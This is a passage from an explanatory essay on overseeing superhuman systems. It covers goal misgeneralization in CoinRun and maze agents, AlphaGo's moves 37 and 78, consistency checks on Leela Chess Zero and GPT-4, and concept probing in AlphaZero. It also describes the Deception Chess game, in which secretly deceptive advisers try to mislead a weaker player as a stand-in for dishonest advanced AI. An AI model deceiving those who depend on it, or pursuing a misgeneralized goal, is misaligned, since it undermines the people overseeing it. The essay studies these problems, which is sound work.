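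Other researchers have looked for information outside the reward. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, showed the language model GPT-4 Turbo examples of a maze agent's behaviour. In 80% of queries, the model identified that the cheese and its location always went together. The researchers then had the model compare pairs of the agent's routes in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and trained the agent further on a reward based on the model's preferences. Results in new mazes improved in seven of ten settings, but not when the cheese had always been in the same square during training.

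Armstrong and colleagues tested a method that their company, Aligned AI, owns. They let an agent explore 50 new CoinRun levels without reward, and the method produced two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level. After a person chose between them, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels, up from 59.13%. A version that pursued both goals, with no human choice, collected it in 65.42%.

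An agent could also ask for help when a situation looks unfamiliar. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert. This raised its scores, but none of their practical methods for deciding when to ask clearly beat asking at random. An agent that asked when it was unsure of its next move mostly did so at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

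### Is it a goal or a habit?

Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal state probably doesn't represent the coin at all. This supports an objection to the idea of goal misgeneralization, that a learned habit shouldn't be called a "goal". The CoinRun agent may simply run right and jump over whatever is in the way, and its dash through the end wall fits that description well.

Some apparent preferences also have mundane causes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, as if it preferred matching colour to matching shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. When offered a green line and a yellow gem, many agents chose the line and others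 chose the gem, although their training differed only in its random starting point. Computers store yellow as a mixture of red and green, and the researchers traced much of the difference to which of these two colour signals an agent happened to rely on.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes to measure how well we can predict a system's actions by assuming it is pursuing a given goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) reply with a philosophical form of the objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing that such a measure depends on how the researcher describes the goal. For example, a mouse that runs to some cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it would run to the cheese in all three cases.

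Defenders of the term can point out that the behaviour is competent and directed, unlike a simple breakdown. Langosco and colleagues devised a statistical test of whether an agent's path through a grid is better explained by the agent heading for some square or by it following an arbitrary rule. The test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness to an agent that reliably went to where its target used to be, and under 7% to an agent that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere.

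The strongest support comes from Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, and most of the agents were trained on one object and then another. The researchers then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects in new mazes. They used some of the choices to give each object an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the ratings correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often, although training had not rewarded consistency. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second.

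Whether "goal" is the right word depends on the agent. Saying that the CoinRun agent "runs right" predicts everything that saying it "wants to reach the end" would predict, so it is enough to describe its behaviour as a habit. The maze network is harder to describe that way, because moving a single internal marker could send it along a new route to a new place. But *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) sets a stricter standard, which requires a goal to combine with new knowledge to change behaviour. The agent that kept following the wrong bot as its penalties mounted did not meet that standard.

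Distinguishing lost skill from a wrong goal is useful even if the goal is only a habit. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that a better model of the world usually helps an agent that makes mistakes, but can make an agent with the wrong goal pursue it more effectively. For example, a CoinRun agent that became better at dodging enemies would run past more coins.

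## AlphaGo's unexpected moves and the problem of judging them

When the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, anyone watching could see that it had gone wrong. A superhuman player is harder to judge, because a move that looks wrong to people may be better than any they would have chosen. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in Seoul while professional Go players commented live. The commentators misjudged some of the strangest moves, and in the game AlphaGo lost, its estimate of its chances of winning was also badly wrong.

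### Move 37

At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, placing a stone diagonally in front of an opposing one to press it towards the edge of the board. Players usually do this on the fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo did it on the fifth, which by conventional thinking gives the opponent too much territory along the edge.

Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, at first took the move for a transmission error, according to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*. A comment on the LessWrong post *What was so great about Move 37* describes how commentators went from "misclick" to "I don't understand" to "this is known to be bad", and finally to surprise that it had worked. A professional commentator's verdict normally settles whether a move was good, but nobody present was stronger than AlphaGo.

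Google, DeepMind's parent company, reported that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing the move. AlphaGo could estimate this because, unlike AlphaZero, it had learned from human experts' games before improving through self-play. Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that the move was initially on the edge of AlphaGo's search and became its first choice after it analyzed the moves that could follow.

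AlphaZero's search formula, with $k = 1$, shows how that can happen. After 10,000 visits, a move that has a probability of 0.0001 and no visits yet gets an exploration bonus of

$$0.0001 \times \frac{\sqrt{10{,}000}}{1 + 0} = 0.01$$

A move with a probability of 0.5 and 5,000 visits gets almost exactly the same bonus. If the search initially rates the two moves as equally good, it is now due to try the unlikely one. If the positions after that move then average even slightly better than those after the likely one, the search will keep returning to it, however rarely people play it.

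Later assessments of move 37 have been favourable. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls it decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place. But Hassabis runs DeepMind and is not a neutral judge, and AlphaGo could have won even if move 37 was poor. Better evidence comes from *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a review by AI Sensei, a service that analyses games with the Go program KataGo. KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. This is still one program's evaluation of another's move, and two programs that learned in similar ways may make the same mistakes.

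The commentators had trouble judging the whole position as well as the one move. Redmond thought Lee had a good chance until the middle of the game. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) quotes no commentator who could tell who was ahead at the halfway point. According to Hassabis, AlphaGo's estimates already showed it winning at that point.

### Winning by half a point

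Other AlphaGo moves seemed to give points away carelessly. In 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Hassabis explained afterwards that AlphaGo "always tries to maximize its probability of winning" rather than its margin of victory (VentureBeat, *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks*, 2017).

Suppose AlphaGo can choose between a quiet defensive move, which gives it a 95% chance of winning by half a point, and an invasion, which gives it a 90% chance of winning by twenty points. If it loses by half a point whenever it loses, its average margin over all games is about 18 points with the invasion and less than half a point with the defensive move. AlphaGo still defends, because it chooses the move most likely to win. A spectator who judges moves by territory would think it had given up almost twenty points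 for nothing.

The margin is a useful proxy goal for human players, because a big lead leaves room for later mistakes. But if developers had trained AlphaGo on ratings from a judge who rewarded territory, it would have learned to choose the invasion and lost more games.

KataGo partly restores the human preference. It predicts the final score as well as the winner, and it adds a small bonus for a better score when it compares moves. In a simplified version with an invented weight, it might choose the move with the highest value of

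$$p + 0.001\,m$$

where $p$ is the probability of winning and $m$ is the average margin in points. The defensive move then gets 0.950 and the invasion 0.918, so KataGo still defends. If the invasion's chance of winning were 94%, it would get about 0.959 and KataGo would invade. A bonus of this size therefore prevents most pointless giveaways and rarely costs a game. It also makes the program's play easier for people to follow, because a move that loses a lot of points is now more likely to be a real mistake.

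### Move 78

AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of game four. At move 78, Lee put a stone in the middle of the board, a move that Google also rated at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's reply was a mistake. WGBH's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports Hassabis's account that the value network put AlphaGo's chance of winning at around 70% at move 79, and that the figure "dived" only at move 87. AlphaGo never recovered and resigned after 180 moves.

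Spectators could not easily have identified the mistake themselves. Business Insider's *Humanity's best Go player finally beat Google's DeepMind computer* noted that AlphaGo's odd moves had usually turned out not to be mistakes. Hassabis, who could see the program's internal estimates, told the public that this one was an error.

*Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that after a day's analysis Redmond was convinced that Lee Sedol's move 78 in game four "didn't actually work", meaning that a correct reply would have defeated it. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (AI Sensei, 2020) agrees that the move should have failed, because KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead. Commentators had called the move brilliant. Experts had therefore underrated a good move by the program in game two and overrated a human move in game four because the program answered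 it badly.

AlphaGo had hardly searched move 78 in advance, perhaps because the move was so rare. That doesn't explain its bad reply, because it chose the reply by searching from the position after move 78. The networks must also have misjudged the possible replies or the positions that followed from them. DeepMind's team was still trying to understand the error the next day. According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, Hassabis said they would work out back in London why AlphaGo had made so many mistakes.

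Some of the later mistakes may have come from the same rule that produces slack moves. If one move loses by three points for certain, and another loses by forty unless the opponent blunders, a program that considers only its chance of winning will choose the second. To an observer, this choice looks like a collapse in play. But the rule doesn't explain move 79, which AlphaGo played when it was still well ahead by its own estimate.

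In game five, AlphaGo made another apparent blunder around move 58, an exchange that let one of its groups of stones die. Fan Hui, a professional player who wrote DeepMind's commentary, could study the program's data. He reports in *Game 5* that AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning barely changed, and that the dead stones soon helped it make a large gain elsewhere. The estimate was above 70% ten moves later and reached 92% by move 144. Fan still calls the choice foolish by the human standard of looking for the best move, and accepts that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to finish the game early.

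AlphaGo's win doesn't settle whether the exchange was a mistake, and neither does the steady estimate. The steady estimate shows only that the value network did not detect a mistake, and it had also failed to detect the fatal error in game four just after it happened.

### Looking for contradictions

A judge who can't tell whether an answer is right can sometimes tell that it contradicts another answer. For example, a forecaster who gives a team a 50% chance of winning a tournament and a 40% chance of getting past the group stage has made at least one error, even if nobody knows how good the team is.

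Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to Leela Chess Zero. If $f(x)$ is the program's evaluation of position $x$, a consistency check requires that

$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \Rightarrow Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \ldots)$$

Here $P$ is a relation between positions that people can verify, such as "one is the mirror image of the other", and $Q$ is what must then hold for the evaluations, such as "they are equal". When a program breaks the rule, at least one of its evaluations is wrong, though the check doesn't reveal which. They used four checks, all simple enough for an amateur to follow:

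- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it.
- **Board transformations.** Without pawns or castling, direction doesn't matter in chess, so rotating or reflecting the board should change nothing.
- **Position mirroring.** If White and Black swap positions and it becomes the other side's turn, the player to move should have the same chances as before.
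- **Recommended moves.** If the program plays what it considers the best move, its evaluation should stay nearly the same. (A small change is legitimate, because uncertainty falls as the game goes on.)

For three of the checks, the researchers took 400,000 positions from a database of real games. The transformations required pawnless positions, which are rare in real games, so the researchers generated 200,000 at random, giving both sides the same set of four pieces and ruling out castling. Leela used 400 visits per evaluation, enough for superhuman play. On its scale from −1 to +1, a difference of 0.5 is the gap between an even position and one with an expected score of 75%. The table gives the share of tests in which the evaluations differed by more than each amount.

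| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Serious failures were rare but still occurred in about 120 of 400,000 positions (0.03%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. Its estimate fell to 0% after the move, which let White force checkmate. The transformations had the highest failure rate partly because Fluri and colleagues compared seven rotations and reflections of each position and kept the largest difference.

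More search helped, but slowly. Eight times as many visits cut the number of failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. If the trend is steady, each doubling of the search removes between about 30% and 47% of the failures. At 1,600 visits, 0.01% of random pawnless positions produced a difference above 0.75. A genetic algorithm that looked for failures, by repeatedly altering positions and keeping those with the largest contradictions, raised this to between 0.08% and 0.2% over three runs. Stockfish, which searches differently, also failed every kind of check.

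Passing the checks would prove little, because a program can be consistent and still be useless or wrong. A program that rated every chess position as exactly even would never contradict itself. In game four, AlphaGo put its chance of winning at about 70% when it made its mistake on move 79, and its estimate stayed high for several moves. A check that compared the positions just before and after that move would probably have found no inconsistency.

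### Advisers who might be lying

Another way to judge a move is to ask stronger players to explain it, but this works only if they want to help. Members of LessWrong tested this with a game they called Deception Chess. A weak player faces a stronger opponent and gets advice from better players, some of whom secretly want the weak player to lose.

*Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which a weak player faced Komodo 12, a computer player on Chess.com, with help from one honest adviser and two deceptive ones. Someone else assigned these roles at random and told only the advisers. The advisers were not allowed to play each other while the weak player watched. Such a game would have shown who was good at chess, and the organisers wanted to imitate a world in which people depend on advanced AI systems and can't safely test them first.

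At least one attempt at deception failed. A deceptive adviser suggested moving the king into the corner, and the weak player and both other advisers called it a terrible move. The deceptive adviser felt unable to withdraw the suggestion, reasoning that an honest adviser would not abandon a judgement about the position unless somebody showed a concrete line of play that refuted it. The adviser later said that the weak player hardly trusted them by then anyway.

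The weak player could safely reject this advice because it was as bad as it looked. Move 37 also looked bad, but it was a good move. Someone who rejects all advice that looks terrible is safe from clumsy liars but will also miss the best moves of a much stronger player. The size of the skill gap therefore matters a lot, and a few amateurs of differing strength can't reproduce the gap between people and AlphaGo.

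A single game is also weak evidence of how well deception works in general. Its result would be hard to interpret, because a weak player who loses to a stronger opponent might have lost without any lies. One reader suggested adding games against a weaker opponent, where a loss would be stronger evidence that the lies did harm. A proper experiment would also need many games in which the same player had no advice, or only honest advice, to show how much the liars had hurt the player's results.

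### What professionals learned

People can become better judges of unexpected moves by studying the programs. A year after the match, Google DeepMind (2017) quoted the professional Zhou Ruiyang as saying that after AlphaGo "no move is impossible to play anymore". Chess grandmasters have since learned from ideas that researchers extracted from AlphaZero's network.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked for such learning in professional games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games for each four-year period. They treated each position as a network whose nodes are groups of stones and areas still in dispute. The link between two nodes is strong if adding a stone at a random point tends to change KataGo's predictions of who will own both. The position's "tension" is the network's largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$. It equals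 $w$ for a network of only two groups joined by a link of strength $w$, rising to $2w$ for three groups all linked to each other at that strength. High tension means that one move can affect several fights at once.

For each period, the researchers averaged the tension at each move and added up the averages for the first 200 moves. The total was fairly level until 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked in 2016–2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. Since 2016, the tension in professionals' games has been close to that in games played by Leela Zero, a Go program that learned by self-play.

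Cerioli and colleagues conclude that professionals learned this style from AI. The peak just after AlphaGo's victory fits that explanation, but the rise had started eight years earlier. They link the start of the rise to older tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone. Those programs were much weaker than AlphaGo, and the evidence that they influenced top professionals is mostly the timing.

Higher tension doesn't necessarily mean better play. Tension is highest in beginners' games, because beginners crowd their stones into local fights and neglect the rest of the board, and it falls steadily as amateurs improve. The researchers therefore argue that the rise in tension in professional games can't simply reflect greater skill. They also found that in balanced positions, people's error rates rose as fights accumulated through the middle of the game, while programs' error rates stayed low. Professionals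 now enter more complicated positions, but they still handle them worse than programs do.

Cerioli and colleagues summarise other studies that link exposure to AI with better and more original moves, but also with players converging on fewer patterns. The drawback for oversight is that this learning took years and relied on the programs themselves. Much of the evidence that a human move is good now comes from engines like KataGo, so people who learn from them may pick up their errors along with their good moves.

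### What a final result tells the judge

The commentators in Seoul could tell who won even if they misjudged every move. A game ends within hours, and developers can have programs play as many games as they want. If a new version wins 55% of 400 games against the old one, its lead is about twice what chance would typically produce, so the developers have fair evidence of progress even if they don't understand the moves.

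A game's result is much less useful for judging a single decision. AlphaGo's loss in game four showed that something had gone wrong, but DeepMind needed the value network's record to help locate the problem. AlphaGo won game five, so the result alone would not have revealed an error at move 58. Rare errors can also remain in a program that wins nearly all its games, as they did in Leela.

Most tasks outside games don't supply even this much. Nobody can score a forecast about 2035 until 2035. If a court refuses to release a suspect on bail, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime while free. Fluri and colleagues chose forecasting and bail decisions as further tests for this reason, and contradictions were far more common in the forecasts than in chess. They asked GPT-4, for example, for the probabilities of two events and for the probability of each if the other happened.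 The answers give two ways of calculating the chance that both events happen:

$$P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$$

In 58.8% of cases GPT-4's two results differed by more than four percentage points.

The researchers then tried to make the model more consistent by telling it to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite were badly mismatched in 2.9% of cases, down from 10.9%, but large disagreements between differently worded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Chess developers who removed one kind of contradiction could play a few hundred games to find out whether the program had become stronger. Developers of a model that makes forecasts about 2035 would have to decide whether to trust the new version long before they could know if its predictions had improved.

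## Finding human and new chess concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances showed DeepMind's team roughly when game four against Lee Sedol went wrong, but not why the program had misjudged the position. A network computes thousands of other unlabeled numbers before producing such an estimate, and concept probing is a way to find out what they encode. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) used it to look for human chess knowledge in a program trained without human games.

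### How a concept probe works

A concept here is anything a program can calculate from a chess position, either a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the player to move still has both bishops, or a number, such as a score for king safety. McGrath and colleagues took many of their concepts from the scoring function of Stockfish 8, an old version of the chess program. Stockfish's developers wrote this function by hand until 2020, so chess players understand its terms. Sandmann and colleagues, who use the same terms, point out that Stockfish 8's playing strength doesn't matter here, because the terms serve only as definitions. McGrath and colleagues also wrote another 116 concepts themselves, covering forks, pins, pawn structure and the like.

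To probe for one concept, the researchers went through these steps:

1. They drew 100,000 positions from a database of human games, and 30,000 more for testing.
2. A program calculated the concept's value, $c_n$, in each position $n$.
3. They fed each position to AlphaZero and recorded its activations, the numbers that the network computes at a given layer. AlphaZero's network has 20 main layers with 16,384 activations each. The list of activations for position $n$ is $\mathbf{z}_n$.
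4. They fitted a probe, a simple formula that estimates the concept from the activations.
5. They measured how accurate the probe was on the test positions.

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant $b$. Fitting means choosing the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

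The first part is the average squared error, and the second penalises large weights. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a weight of 2 adds 0.02 to the total, so an activation gets that weight only if using it lowers the average squared error by more than 0.02. Most weights therefore end up at zero, which is why researchers call the probe sparse. Without the penalty, a probe with 16,384 inputs might compute the concept from scattered details, and we would learn little about AlphaZero from its success.

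Suppose, with invented numbers, that the concept is material balance, measured in pawns from the point of view of the player to move. Fitting has set every weight but one to zero, and the probe is $2a - 0.5$, where $a$ is the remaining activation. On four test positions it does as follows:

| Position | Activation $a$ | Probe's estimate | True balance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.25 |
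| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.25 |

The squared errors add up to 1. Someone who ignored the activations and always guessed the average balance, which is 1, would have squared errors adding up to 10. The usual score for a probe compares the two totals:

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{10} = 0.9$$

A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

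McGrath and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to AlphaZero's raw input and to the activations of an untrained network with random parameters, because a score of 0.9 would mean little if the concept were easy to predict directly from the board. They also checked that a probe could not predict random labels. If the trained network scores far above these baselines, the difference must come from its training.

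The network can only make information about the position easier to read. It can't add any, because everything it computes comes from the input. In a 2021 preprint, McGrath and colleagues give the example of a picture with scrambled pixels, which contains all the information in the original even though nobody can see what it shows.

### Human concepts in a self-taught program

McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate probe for every concept at every layer, and repeated this for versions of the network saved over a million training steps. Many concepts were hard to read until about step 32,000, then quickly became much easier. In the trained network, probe accuracy typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. After 64,000 steps, probes from layer ten onwards predicted Stockfish's total score, which combines all its other terms, with an $r^2$ above 0.75. A second training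 run from a different random start gave similar results.

A few concepts remained almost unreadable, most of them involving pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The researchers suspect that the penalty on weights is partly to blame, since there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces and a sparse probe can use only a few activations. A low score is therefore weak evidence that AlphaZero lacks a concept. Stockfish's measure of threats became readable in the early layers and then less so in the later ones. The network may use this information and then discard it, or may store it in a form too complicated for a simple probe to read.

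McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors. In 12 of them, the probe scored White's position much higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore such a capture because Stockfish's search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the coming capture. The activations therefore seem to reflect at least one move of look-ahead. Researchers have since probed Leela Chess Zero for moves further in the future.

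AlphaZero's openings developed quite differently from those of human players. The researchers measured how widely a player's first moves are spread by their entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of move $i$. Before training, AlphaZero gave all 20 legal first moves about the same probability, which makes 4.32 bits. After a million steps the average had fallen to 2.86 bits, the same as choosing evenly among about seven moves. Human play became more varied over time. Nearly all recorded games from before 1800 begin by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and their entropy is only 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century the figure for top players was 1.87 bits, or between three and four equally likely moves.

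This comparison is loose because the database has only 135 games from before 1800. Their players already knew the game well, whereas AlphaZero's record starts with random play. AlphaZero's training also deliberately adds randomness to its moves, which keeps more openings in use.

Separate training runs also settled on different openings. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies that experts consider about equally good. Two of four runs gave one of them, the Berlin defence, a probability of around 90%. The other two gave it less than 8% and strongly preferred the alternative. The runs differed only in their random starting point, as did the maze agents that chose by colour or by shape. Networks that encode much the same concepts can therefore learn to prefer different moves.

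### Information that a network may not use

A successful probe shows that information is present at some layer, but the network may never use it. The probe may also be detecting something that correlates with the concept instead of the concept itself. A probe for king safety, for example, might be detecting how many pieces stand near the king. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

The natural test is to change the activations and see whether the program plays differently, as Mini and colleagues did when they swapped the cheese channels in their maze network. This is harder in chess, where changing the position to alter one concept can alter others too. For example, if a queen is shielding her king from attack, moving her out of danger exposes the king to check. Editing the activations directly avoids this problem, but it may put the network into a state that no real position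 would produce, and its response might then be meaningless.

McGrath and colleagues used a less direct method. They tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimate $v$ from a list of concept values $\mathbf{c}$, with the formula

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c} + b)$$

in which $\tanh$ keeps the result between −1 and +1. When the concepts were simply the differences in the number of each kind of piece, the weights settled close to the values that beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen. With Stockfish's broader concepts, material was important early in training, while king safety and mobility gained most of their weight from about step 32,000.

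Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the researchers, reached similar conclusions by watching games between versions of AlphaZero before he saw the other results. He thought the version from step 16,000 estimated the value of pieces only crudely. It lost all 100 games to the version from step 32,000. He thought the main improvement over the next 32,000 steps was in king safety.

AlphaZero encodes Stockfish's "imbalance" term, which gives bonuses for certain combinations of pieces, but hardly seems to use it in its evaluations. Probes could read the term from AlphaZero's early layers but no longer could by the last of the main layers, and its weight in the value formula was close to zero. A probe fitted only to the early layers would have made the term seem more relevant to AlphaZero's judgement than it was. But the formula only captures correlation, so even a large weight would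 not prove that AlphaZero uses a concept to evaluate positions.

Another way to test whether a system uses a concept is to set up a situation that requires it. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) did this in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of pieces. One useful pattern is the bridge, made of two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of the cells, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

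Lovering and colleagues probed an AlphaZero-style agent for nine concepts of this kind. As a baseline, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which keeps all the information but destroys the patterns, and they counted only the probes' accuracy above that baseline. Patterns that could win the game at once were easiest to read in the final layers, and those that would help only later in the middle layers.

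They then built 100 boards for each connecting pattern. On each board, the agent would win if it answered the opponent's moves correctly and lose if it didn't. By the end of training, it could use all the connecting patterns to win. The agent passed these tests earlier in training when it used tree search than when it used its policy network alone, so the search probably found the right replies by trying them out, and the network then learned them through training.

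These tests show that the agent can do what the concept requires, which no probe can show. They don't connect this ability to the activations the probe reads. For example, the researchers did not check whether the agent made mistakes on the same boards as the probe. On every test board the opponent was also about to complete a winning chain, so the agent might have passed partly because it tends to block such chains in general.

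Stockfish allows a different comparison because it has had both a handwritten scoring function and a neural network. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) estimated how much each human concept contributes to the evaluations of both. They used Shapley values, which average what a concept adds over every order in which the concepts could be added. Suppose that material alone explains 60% of the variation in a program's evaluations, mobility alone explains 30%, and the two together explain 70%. Material adds 60 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 50, and the same calculation gives mobility a value of 20.

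Researchers found that the network could detect some threats without any search, much as AlphaZero's activations reflected upcoming queen captures. Stockfish gained about 80 Elo points when it first adopted a network, even though the network slowed its search.

In the doctoral thesis *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta*, Pálsson (2024) reports that probing results are only moderately correlated with the importance of concepts. The concepts that probes read best are therefore an unreliable guide to what drives a program's play. In part of their work on Leela, Sandmann and colleagues instead calculate how the moves favoured at each layer would change the Stockfish 8 concepts, which ties the concepts to choices of move without relying on how well probes can read them.

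### Looking for concepts that people lack

Even perfect probes for human concepts would find only what people already know to look for. The probe readings from AlphaZero levelled off around layer ten, so the later layers may be selecting moves or computing things not on the researchers' list of concepts. McGrath and colleagues also broke the activations down into recurring patterns without using a list, but could not explain most of those in the later layers.

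Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a similar decline in a much larger network, with 270 million parameters, that plays at grandmaster level. Concepts such as control of the centre could be read from the early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from the deeper layers with only 50–65%. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". The fall in accuracy alone doesn't establish this, since the deeper layers might no longer use the human concepts or might store them in a more complicated form.

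Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for new concepts without any human labels. They started from AlphaZero's own choices. When its search prefers one line of play to another, there may be an idea that the chosen line carries out and the rejected line doesn't. The researchers recorded the activations after each move of both lines, $\mathbf{z}^+_t$ for the chosen line and $\mathbf{z}^-_t$ for the rejected one. They then looked for a concept vector $\mathbf{v}$, a list of weights that scores the chosen line at least as high at every step:

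$$\min \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^+_t \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^-_t \ \text{ for all } t$$

Here $\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, so the method favours vectors that use few activations. A vector of zeros would satisfy the conditions as written, so a working version must require a positive gap between the lines.

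Suppose there are only two activations and the required gap is 1. The chosen line produces (3, 1) and then (4, 2), and the rejected line produces (1, 2) and then (1, 1). The smallest vector that works is (0.5, 0), which gives gaps of 1 and 1.5. A positive weight on the second activation alone would fail, because that activation is higher in the rejected line on the first move.

If AlphaZero chose a line to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues also added rejected lines that branch off later in the plan, because each extra condition rules out some vectors that fit by accident. Many of these vectors still remain when a layer has 16,384 activations, so the researchers filtered the candidates in two ways.

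The filter for teachability used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. For each concept, the researchers collected positions in which the concept's vector separated the chosen line from a rejected one. As the student, they picked the latest version whose preferred move matched the finished program's in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to match the finished program's move probabilities in some of the positions, then tested it on the others. Students learned much faster from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After fifty passes through a small set of examples, a student did as well on the concept as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

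To test for novelty, the researchers extracted one set of basic patterns from the activations that grandmasters' games produce in AlphaZero, $\mathbf{u}^h_i$, and another from those that AlphaZero's own games produce, $\mathbf{u}^a_i$. They tried to rebuild each concept vector from $k$ patterns of either set. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert \mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\mathbf{u}^h_i\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert \mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\mathbf{u}^a_i\Big\rVert^2$$

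They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns rebuilt it better for every $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Out of 10,000 candidates, about 175 would survive both filters.

The method goes well beyond a list of human concepts, but it tests novelty by comparing AlphaZero's games with human games, rather than with what human players know. A plan that grandmasters fully understand could pass as new if they rarely get to play it, perhaps because their opponents know how to prevent it. The two sets of games also differ little by the researchers' own measure. At one late layer, activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, about 5% more than the 7,857 for human games.

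It is harder to say whether AlphaZero uses these vectors when it chooses a move. The vectors come from its actual choices, and the teaching results show that the positions they pick out have something learnable in common, but neither fact proves that the choices depend on the vectors. The study's 2023 preprint includes a more direct test, which amplifies a vector inside the network.

Alignment researchers are interested in such methods because people can't supply labels for ideas they don't have. A LessWrong post, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, connects the study to Collin Burns's argument that methods without human labels should keep working on superhuman systems. The study's teachability filter suits the aim of improving human chess, but overseers looking for a hidden flaw would also need to know about ideas that are hard to teach, and some of those may be among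 the 97.6% that the filter removed.

### Four grandmasters take lessons

Schut and colleagues tested the surviving concepts on four top grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

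| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The published table prints the last score as 7 of 15, but the gain of 6 percentage points beside it fits 7 of 16.)

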